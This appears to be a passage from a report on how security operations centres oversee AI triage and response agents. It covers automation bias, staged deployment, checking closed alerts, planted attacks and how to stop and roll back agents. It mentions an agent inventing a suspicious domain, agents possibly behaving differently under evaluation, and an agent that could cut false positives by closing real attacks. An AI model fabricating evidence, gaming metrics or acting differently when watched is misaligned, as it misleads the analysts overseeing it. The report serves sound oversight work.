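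Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. On one of these, an analyst asked where a suspicious web domain listed by the Companion had come from, and found that it appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The researchers coded the records of every ticket for fabrications and found no others. That is encouraging, but one detected fabrication is too few to estimate a rate.

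Layout also seems to have affected how much of the agent's draft reports analysts accepted. Partway through the study, the researchers added a version of the Companion's standard instructions that changed only the report's layout. The median similarity between draft and final report was 94% with the new layout and 70% with the old one, although the agent reasoned and searched in the same way. The new layout was used for only 15 tickets, and analysts chose which version to use, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

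An earlier field study, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), recorded a more limited use of AI. It analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the firm's security systems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, reports that 31% of these queries were about interpreting or writing commands and 22% were about writing and editing text. Analysts mostly asked for help in understanding evidence and made the decisions themselves. They preferred evidence and context to ready-made answers, according to *AI cybersecurity study*, a summary by CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research.

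The study shows that analysts can use a model without letting it make their decisions. It examined what they asked the model but didn't test how well they noticed wrong answers. Asking what a command does also differs from reviewing an agent's report, because the analyst starts from their own question rather than the agent's verdict.

Practitioners worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against the available evidence. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations and asked them to rate five risks of language models. Over-reliance received the highest rating. A few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output, and others may have been reluctant to say so. One SOC manager predicted that staff would skip a review because earlier ones had found nothing, then skip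 more until the model was making decisions without anyone noticing. This is plausible, but the interviews did not measure how often it happens.

### Experiments with security tasks

Controlled studies show that AI can make people faster and more accurate on average. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared people who investigated simulated alerts with and without Dropzone AI's agent. The AI group finished 45% to 61% faster and was 22% to 29% more accurate. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the study randomly assigned 148 participants to the two groups. It also reports that Dropzone AI supported the project and that, according to the Alliance, the company did not influence the findings.

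AI assistance can raise analysts' average accuracy even when they are very poor at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose that analysts alone judge 70 of 100 alerts correctly and the AI judges 90 correctly. Analysts who accept every AI verdict will then score 90 without catching a single mistake. The study also focused on escalated alerts where a person has to validate a malicious finding, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), so it provides little evidence about whether analysts would notice an attack that an agent had dismissed.

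How an agent explains its verdict may change how carefully people review it. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) gave 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students simulated alerts with AI recommendations. Each participant saw four alerts with each of four styles of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Reported workload (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
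|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

The third style might tell the analyst that the alert would have a lower priority if its source address were not on a list of known threats. It took the most effort, but people could see which fact the verdict depended on and check it. People read the written reasons fastest. Novices sometimes accepted these uncritically, while experienced staff were warier of them.

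The experiment had no group that worked without AI, and Rajhans reports no separate results for alerts where the AI's recommendation was wrong. The 82% therefore can't be used to calculate the share of AI mistakes that people caught. The results for each style come from only 96 decisions (24 people with four alerts each). Rajhans treats the design advice drawn from them as preliminary. He works at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor.

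*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better with less data. The tool selects the network measurements that seem most relevant to an alert. It shows how the data support or count against each type of attack, but gives no verdict. Thirteen people classified four alerts with each of three displays. Only one of them had used intrusion-detection systems before.

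| | All measurements | ContextBuddy's selection only | Selection, with the rest available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Correct on a low-confidence false positive | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

When participants saw everything on the screen, none recognised the false positive, a harmless event that a classifier had mistaken for an attack. More than half recognised it when they saw only a selection. The full display always came last, so tiredness may explain part of its poor result. Trained analysts would also know better which measurements to ignore. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that reviewers catch more mistakes when they receive every log line than when they receive only the relevant ones.

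The timings also suggest that anyone who examines the data will need more than two minutes per approval. At 142 seconds per alert, a person could handle about 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift without a break, and at 187 seconds about 150.

### Evidence from outside security

Studies in other fields have directly measured how often people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its shape. In most trials, they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer.

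When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer and members of the public had an 18.2% chance, as estimated with a statistical model. The raw figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice rounds against 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for that difference, but the public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar.

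Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem. About half of the advice was correct, so the cadets' 229 rejections in 516 trials would mean they turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The study counted advice as followed only if participants changed their answer, so those who already had the right answer and kept it seem to count as having rejected the advice.

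SOC reviewers may well do worse than either group. In the trials behind these figures, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the screen showed everything needed to check it. An analyst at an approval gate usually sees the agent's proposal first and has to look for the evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took more work, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Labelling data is very different from incident response, but a SOC could easily create the same obstacle by letting analysts approve an agent's action with one button while requiring a long form to refuse it.

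Reviewers may also become less careful as an agent improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate agent can still let fewer mistakes through overall. Suppose the agent's error rate in the first example falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of errors the analyst misses rises from 25% to 60%. About 3 wrong actions then go through each day instead of 6. But if the agent does propose something disastrous, such as isolating the payroll server for no reason, the analyst is much less likely to stop it than before.

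### Why reading the agent's summary is not an independent check

Two checks are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary isn't an independent check, because the analyst bases their judgement on any false facts the summary contains.

In the payroll case, the request at 02:25 might read: "Sign-in from a new country on an unknown device, new forwarding rule, no leave recorded. Disable the account?" The analyst can check whether the conclusion follows from these facts, and it does. But they can't see that the agent used an outdated copy of the leave calendar. A second analyst who read the same summary would probably approve the request too, so adding reviewers would not help.

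The size of the loss depends on how many mistakes come from wrong or missing facts and how many from bad reasoning. Suppose that, of the 24 wrong requests in the first example, 16 rest on a false or missing fact and 8 on bad reasoning from true facts. An analyst who sees only the summary can spot only the 8 reasoning mistakes. If they catch three-quarters of those, they catch 6 and miss 18 of the 24. If they could also see the underlying records and caught three-quarters of all the mistakes, they would miss 6.

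The Companion's invented domain was the first kind of mistake. Nothing in the draft distinguished it from a domain that a search had returned. A confidence score would not have helped, because the agent that made the error would also have produced the score.

### Three remedies and what they cost

Analysts used the Companion more after its reports began to show raw evidence. The first reports gave accurate search results as text, but analysts would not rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had ordinary software attach a screenshot of each source page, which the text-only model could not have produced itself. Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change, and on 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the deployment.

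This is good evidence that source records increase analysts' trust, but weaker evidence that they help analysts detect errors. An analyst can use a screenshot to confirm what a page displayed, but it won't show them that the agent never ran a particular search.

The main drawback of showing reviewers all the data is the extra time it takes. In the ContextBuddy study, people took 45 seconds longer per alert with all the data than with a selection of it, which would add three hours to 240 reviews. A short list is therefore better, but an agent that has reached the wrong conclusion may also pick the wrong records. Software could instead attach the same few records to every alert of one type. For the payroll rule, these might be the two active sessions, the forwarding rule, and the leave entry with the date of the copy.

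**The analyst can judge first**, seeing the evidence and recording a verdict before learning what the agent concluded. The agent's answer then can't anchor the first judgement, and if the two disagree, the analyst and the SOC know the case needs a closer look. Kahn and colleagues used this order, and some people still switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so its results don't show how much the order helps.

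Judging first can also lead people to dismiss good advice. The ContextBuddy paper by Singh and colleagues notes from earlier research that delayed recommendations can reduce over-reliance but may cause under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who distrust AI. Under-reliance can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. The equivalent in a SOC is an analyst who rejects a correct recommendation to contain an intruder.

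Independent judgement is also slow. If each judgement takes ten minutes, 240 take 40 hours, or five analysts' shifts. Six a day take one hour, so a SOC has time for this when actions are rare and damaging, such as isolating the payroll server.

The agent can **list the evidence for and against each explanation** instead of arguing for one verdict. In the clerk's case, the unknown device and the forwarding rule point to a thief, while a sign-in from a hotel's network would point to a holiday. ContextBuddy presented evidence this way in all three displays, including the two with the worst results, so the study can't isolate the format's effect.

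Rajhans ran the closest test of a two-sided list, using explanations of what would change the verdict. Accuracy was 78% with these explanations and 71% with written reasons, but people took 4.5 seconds longer per alert, or 18 minutes over 240 alerts, and found the explanations much more tiring. A two-sided list may also make a weak objection look as important as strong evidence, which could delay urgent containment. The agent still writes both sides, and practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues warned that a model can reason convincingly towards a wrong answer and that its source citations are not always reliable.

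A reasonable starting point is to attach to every request the records that decided the verdict and one line on what would change it, and to reserve independent judgement for the few actions that would do the most damage. No study has yet tested this combination on SOC analysts with deliberately wrong proposals, which would measure m directly.

### Whether analysts lose their skills

Reviewers can catch an agent's mistakes only if they could have investigated the alert themselves. Critics of automation worry that this ability will fade as agents take over routine alerts, because analysts learn to recognise attacks by working through them. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed compared the problem to the decline of map-reading and expected a generation that depends entirely on the model. Some interviewees also argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, which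 would mean that the junior staff who gain most from an agent's help are the least able to check it.

These are forecasts, and short-term measurements of beginners are more hopeful. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested 34 people on detecting phishing emails and 24 on detecting network intrusions. Working with a language model reduced false positives in the phishing task and false negatives in the intrusion task. Participants also showed a learning effect when they later worked alone, which the researchers take as a sign that models can support long-term skill development.

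That result doesn't refute the critics' claim. Practice alone may account for some of the improvement, and a beginner can learn from a model's explanations in an afternoon even if an expert loses an unused skill over two years. To detect such a loss, researchers would have to test experienced analysts without AI before and after many months of working with an agent, which neither the field studies nor these experiments did.

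The usual reply is that agents free analysts for harder cases. One of the Companion's heaviest users said it took over the boring procedural work and left more time for analysis. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the three main users saved 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. The estimate is rough because they timed the assisted work but relied on analysts' recollections for the unassisted work. One analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the Companion, longer than the 8 minutes they had estimated for a routine ticket by hand, although the recorded time included interruptions.

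Whether the saved time builds skill depends on what managers do with it. An analyst who saves five minutes on each of 20 tickets gains 100 minutes a shift. The analyst could spend that time hunting for intruders that detection rules missed, or a manager could assign another dozen tickets. The study did not track how analysts used the time.

It also can't show how newcomers would learn. The researchers offered the Companion only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all with at least six months there, to reduce the risk that users would overlook its errors. The restriction also ensures that new analysts first learn to investigate by hand. By the final weeks, though, one experienced user said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

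A SOC could test its own analysts for skill loss by giving each of them 20 old alerts with known outcomes every quarter, to solve without the agent. At ten minutes an alert, this would take just over three hours per person. A falling score would mean that the analyst is becoming a weaker check on the agent, and that the SOC would cope less well if the agent went offline during an attack.

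## How organisations introduce, check and stop agents

Analysts overlook some of an agent's mistakes, so a SOC should learn how often the agent is wrong before relying on its verdicts. SOCs usually introduce an agent in stages, giving it more authority when its results are good and taking authority back when they are not.

### From past alerts to live containment

A typical introduction has five stages.

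| Stage | What the agent does | What the SOC measures | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past alerts | Investigates closed cases with known outcomes | Missed attacks, false alarms, failed searches | It misses attacks that analysts caught |
| Silent running | Investigates live alerts, but analysts don't see its verdicts | Disagreements with analysts, speed, outages | It often fails to find evidence that analysts found |
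| Recommendation | Proposes verdicts and actions, and analysts decide | Proposals overruled, planted mistakes approved | Analysts approve planted mistakes or overrule it often |
| Reversible action | Closes some alerts and takes actions that are easy to undo | Missed attacks among closures, wrongful containment, time to undo it | It exceeds its limits, or a mistake goes unnoticed for too long |
| Wider use | Takes on one more alert type or action at a time | The same, separately for each addition | Errors rise, or its model, instructions or tools change |

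Testing an agent on past alerts takes little effort, but the result is easy to misread. Levi reports in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* that Salesforce ran its triage agent on historical cases and that it agreed with the company's analysts roughly 95% of the time. If one alert in 1,000 is an attack, an agent that closed every alert would agree with perfect analysts 99.9% of the time. A SOC therefore has to score known attacks separately. It also has to hide the analysts' closing notes from the agent, because they contain the verdict.

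Silent running shows how the agent copes with slow searches, missing logs and new kinds of alert. In the payroll case, the response agent would write "disable the account" in a log that the analyst can't see, and the software would send no command. When the agent and the analyst disagree, a second analyst can reinvestigate without knowing who reached which verdict. A small SOC learns little about missed attacks at this stage, because 100 alerts a day and one attack per 1,000 alerts means only about three attacks a month.

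The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which the agent starts behind restricted interfaces or in a sandbox, and its access and autonomy increase together. They advise organisations to evaluate the agent continuously to decide when to widen its scope and when to roll it back. They also suggest using software that automatically cuts an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and prioritising the review of cases where a guardrail was triggered or a person refused an action.

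They set no error rate at which an agent should lose authority, so each SOC has to choose its own. It should do this before launch, because managers may be reluctant to give up the time saved once the agent is running. For example, the response agent could be limited to recommending actions after two wrongful lockouts in a week. If it locks 20 accounts a week, this rule would demote it in about 6% of weeks at a 2% error rate and about 82% of weeks at a 15% error rate. Software can apply the rule overnight without waking a manager, provided a person or another system has identified the lockouts as wrongful.

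### What organisations leave to people

Companies that describe their own agents mostly let them investigate freely but close only simple cases. Salesforce staff handle cases where the agent has low confidence and spot-check the automated decisions. Levi presents timeline reconstruction and some automated response as future work that needs strong safeguards against disrupting users.

*Scaling Security in the Age of AI, Part 2* (Jessurun and Franklin, 2026) reports that an agent at TRM Labs, a blockchain analytics company, closes 17% of incoming security alerts by itself and escalates the rest with the context it has gathered. It costs about 29 cents per alert. For irreversible actions, the agent posts a risk report with "Proceed" and "Cancel" buttons, and ordinary software waits for a person to click. The agent can also write code changes, but people merge them. Jessurun and Franklin don't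 report how many of the closed alerts were real attacks.

Anthropic's security team uses a system called CLUE to triage every alert before an analyst sees it. CLUE checks internal messages, documents and code for an explanation, then gives a verdict and a confidence score that analysts use to decide where to focus. The team reviews these verdicts and tracks disagreements.

Slack's security engineers began with a prototype in May 2025 that used a prompt of about 300 words. According to Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, the prototype sometimes produced excellent work and sometimes jumped to a convenient conclusion. Telling it to question its evidence helped only partly, so the engineers split the investigation into separate model calls with fixed output formats and made questioning the evidence a separate step. In one case, an expert agent judged that a process handled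 credentials safely, but a critic agent found that the process had exposed a credential. On-call staff now supervise the investigations instead of gathering evidence.

An unnamed security chief at a Fortune 500 company told Asplund in an interview, *CISO at F500 Company on automating security operations with AI agents*, "We don't want full automation with all decisions being made by AI." *Selective Autonomy for SOC Operations*, Sacra's commentary on the interview, reports that people validate each of the agent's recommendations and that the company is considering autonomy only for low-risk steps such as closing duplicate alerts. Figma builds its limits into the tools. Code changes written by Figma's security agents stay drafts by default, according to InfoQ (2026).

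None of these companies describes an agent that locks accounts or isolates machines by itself. They chose what to publish, though, and some have a product to promote. Anthropic sells the model behind CLUE, and Salesforce, which owns Slack, sells AI agents.

Sophos runs a SOC for 40,000 customers. Sophos (2026) reports that AI closed 52% of cases over twelve months without a person. Analysts decide before any action in high-stakes cases and supervise the AI on routine ones. Hovor, in *Sophos AI Agents*, describes analysts who confirm findings, refine conclusions and take action, but they cannot do this for every case if AI closes about half of them alone.

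A 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners suggests that the cautious approach is more common. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained* quotes the survey as finding that 57% of teams that run AI in their SOC require a person to review every verdict, and 30% let AI carry out low-risk actions automatically. The sample matches that of the Prophet Security survey by Kohgadai, so this is probably the same vendor-funded study.

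### Claims of saved time and better accuracy

Microsoft has published two studies of its own security products. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that sorts emails reported by employees. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examined organisations that had adopted the Security Copilot assistant. The table lists them alongside the Cloud Security Alliance's experiment and three companies' own figures, including those from the software company Superhuman in *New Threats Demand New Approaches*.

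| Source | Claim | Compared with | Who ran or supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | 6.5 times as many malicious emails found per minute of analysts' time | Randomly assigned analysts without the agent | Microsoft |
| Bono and colleagues | Incidents resolved 30% faster in the third month | Similar organisations that had not adopted the assistant | Microsoft |
| Cloud Security Alliance (2025) | Investigations 45% to 61% faster | Randomly assigned participants without the AI agent | The Alliance, with support from the agent's vendor |
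| Sophos | Automated response 89 seconds after a case opens | Nothing | Sophos |
| Anthropic | 1,870 hours of work saved in 30 days | An estimate of the time by hand | Anthropic |
| Superhuman | First triage takes 4 minutes instead of 30 to 45 | Its own earlier process | Superhuman |

The phishing trial has the strongest design, with 167 professional analysts in three groups. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and the third received emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. Each analyst judged 25 emails. The calculation behind the 6.5 figure assumes that analysts read only the emails the agent flags and that the agent closes the rest. About 83% of the gain came from this shorter queue and 17% from the verdicts and explanations.

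The 6.5-fold gain also depends on the agent being perfect, as it was on the 93 emails in the trial's collection. Only 11 of these were malicious, and catching all 11 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. Bono reports that the agent's precision and recall were about 80% in Microsoft's larger internal samples. At that accuracy the gain falls to 5.0-fold, and to 3.1-fold if a fifth of the emails are malicious.

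Those gains may come with more missed attacks. With the 80%-accurate agent, the combined system caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone. The difference was not statistically significant, which Bono takes as a sign that protection did not suffer, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of a few percentage points.

The trial also measured how well analysts catch an agent's mistakes. Bono gave some malicious emails a false "not malicious" verdict with a plausible reason. Analysts who saw that verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54% of analysts agreed, but 48% of those working alone made the same mistake, so the verdict had little measurable effect.

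The evidence from live operations is weaker. Bono and colleagues compared 89 adopters with 88 similar organisations across 95,522 incidents. They found no significant effect in the first two months and a barely significant one in the third (p = 0.049). They acknowledge that an organisation might buy the assistant because its security budget had grown, in which case extra staff could explain the faster work. The study also included only incidents resolved within 12 hours and did not check whether analysts had resolved them correctly. A separate Microsoft experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found gains of about 35% in accuracy and 30% in speed, but IT administrators do different work from SOC analysts.

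The Cloud Security Alliance's speed figures come from two simulated alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. The control group used Amazon's and Microsoft's ordinary security tools. The Cloud Security Alliance also reports accuracy gains of 22% and 29%, but Virtualization Review gives scores of 97% against 86% and 85% against 81%, which are relative improvements of about 13% and 5%. The two sets of accuracy figures may measure different things, so the speed result is safer to cite until someone reconciles them.

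The companies' own figures mostly describe how much work the AI did. Sophos's 89-second figure covers only cases that the AI is authorised to resolve, and Sophos gives no error rate. Anthropic's figure of 1,870 hours is based on the assumption that people would otherwise have run the same searches, yet its analysts used to leave weaker signals unexamined for lack of time. Anthropic reports that false positives fell from about one in three alerts to 7%, but an agent could also achieve such a fall by closing every doubtful alert, including those for real attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed and that it is still working out how often CLUE or the company's analysts miss something.

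### How to check the alerts an agent closed

The obvious check is to reinvestigate a random sample of closed alerts. If a share u of closures are missed attacks, the chance that n sampled closures contain none is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest u that remains plausible after a clean sample:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

A clean sample of 300 therefore shows with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of closures are missed attacks, but this limit is almost useless when attacks are rare. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them attacks, 1% of a day's closures would be about 100 alerts, ten times the number of attacks. Even an agent that closed every alert would pass the check about 74% of the time, because the chance of finding no attacks in a sample of 300 would be 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 0.74.

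To show that the agent misses no more than one attack in ten, the SOC would need to establish that no more than about 0.01% of the agent's closures are missed attacks. This would require checking a sample of 30,000 closures and finding no missed attacks. At ten minutes per closure, the review would take 5,000 hours.

A SOC can get more from the same effort by sampling closed alerts where a missed attack is more likely or would do more harm. Good candidates include alerts about administrators' accounts and alerts closed after empty searches, 18.4% of which were missed attacks in Tsegai and colleagues' test. The result applies only to the group sampled, so the SOC should also check some closed alerts at random in case it missed attacks elsewhere.

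Reviewers should not know the agent's verdict, because Bono's results suggest that someone who opens a case marked "closed as harmless" will often agree. The SOC can mix closed alerts with escalated ones, remove the agent's conclusions and have the reviewer investigate each alert from scratch. Reviewers will still miss some attacks. If they miss 17%, as the analysts who saw no verdict did, and find no attacks in a sample of 300 closed alerts, the SOC can estimate that attacks make up no more than about 1.2% of the alerts the agent closed.

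Planted attacks measure the miss rate more efficiently because every test contains an attack. A team could sign in to a spare account from a new country, create a forwarding rule and see whether the agent escalates the alert. If the agent catches all 60 planted attacks, the formula gives an upper limit of 4.9% on its miss rate. If it misses one, the limit rises to about 8%.

These limits hold only for attacks like the planted ones. Testing an agent on sixty suspicious forwarding rules provides no evidence about how it handles stolen files, and sixty near-identical rules are little better than one. The team should vary the location, timing, device and wording of the rules. It should also give the test accounts ordinary names and past activity, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

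Real incidents provide another check. When the SOC learns of an attack from an employee or an outside firm, it should look for earlier alerts about the same accounts and machines and find out who closed them. The SOC can't calculate a miss rate this way, because nobody knows how many attacks remain undiscovered, but it can identify a kind of attack that the planted tests left out.

### How to stop an agent and undo its work

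Suppose that at 02:40 the analyst finds that the response agent is locking accounts on the strength of a false note in the case record. Switching off the model is not enough, because other products may already have accepted its commands. The analyst needs to:

1. Block the agent's commands at the gateway, disable its identity and revoke its tokens. The gateway matters because some products accept a token until it expires.
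2. Cancel commands that are still waiting. An isolation order for a sleeping laptop, for example, will still take effect after the agent has lost its access.
3. Save the agent's instructions, memory and logs before anyone resets it.
4. List everything the agent has done since the fault began, including the alerts it closed.
5. Check each action and reverse the wrong ones, starting with those that disrupt the most people.

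Reversing all the agent's actions at once would be quicker but dangerous. If the agent had locked 40 accounts and intruders had compromised three of them, a bulk reversal would let those intruders back in. The analyst could restore accounts in bulk only if other evidence, such as a phone call to each user, had cleared them.

Closed alerts can take far longer to correct. If the agent had been closing 9,800 alerts a day and the fault began three days earlier, the SOC would have 29,400 closures to reconsider. Staff could not read them all, so they might run the alerts through an earlier version of the agent that they trust and start with those where the two versions disagree.

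Any on-call analyst should be able to stop the agent without asking permission, since a needless stop usually does less harm than another hour of wrongful lockouts. The stop control should work regardless of what the model outputs, as TRM Labs' confirmation buttons do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. They also recommend designing systems so that some functions keep working when others fail. The payroll SOC could withdraw the response agent's containment tools and leave the triage agent running, provided the fault did not begin in the triage agent.

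The SOC must then manage without whatever it has switched off. TRM Labs' agent closes 17% of alerts, so if it stopped, people would have about 20% more alerts to handle. Sophos's analysts would have a little more than twice as many cases, assuming the same number arrived. A SOC that depends this heavily on an agent needs staff it can call in, written playbooks for the most common alerts, and a list of low-priority alerts that can wait until the agent returns. A few planned shifts without the agent each year would test these arrangements and help analysts keep their skills.

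### When to test an agent again

An agent may behave differently months after passing its tests. Its verdicts can change because of a new model, an edited instruction, an extra tool, a changed log format or its own memory. According to InfoQ, Figma's security agents store past alerts, guidance on behaviour and what they have learned about databases. Their answers can therefore change without anyone releasing a new version. TRM Labs' agent drafts improvements to its own reference documents, but people review each one before the agent can use it.

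The SOC should save the model version, instructions, tools and memory together so it can return to a combination it has tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of versioning, with a way to roll back to known good behaviour.

Before a new version of an agent goes live, the SOC can run the old and new versions on the same past alerts and planted attacks. If they differ on 40 of 2,000 alerts, analysts need to examine only those 40 to see what the change did. This comparison can't reveal attacks that both versions miss, so the set must include attacks with known answers. An agent may also give different verdicts on identical alerts, so the SOC should test important cases more than once rather than rely on one correct answer. Anthropic treats this variation as useful, because a second run sometimes takes a different route through the evidence and finds what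 the first missed.

TRM Labs runs more than 1,100 tests before each change to its agent's code and adds a new test after every incident. Jessurun and Franklin report that no type of incident has recurred. The tests cover time limits, permissions and instructions hidden in text, among other things. They are necessary, but they don't measure how many attacks the agent misses. The company also runs a second copy of the agent in separate message channels, where engineers can try a change before it reaches the live service.

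Changes to how an agent presents its reports need testing on people. When researchers changed only the layout of the Companion's reports, analysts appeared to keep more of the text, so a new layout could also affect how many mistakes they catch. After any substantial change, the agent should return to silent running for the affected alerts while the old version continues to handle them. If the SOC rents its model and the provider has withdrawn the old version, analysts and playbooks have to handle those alerts until the new version has passed.
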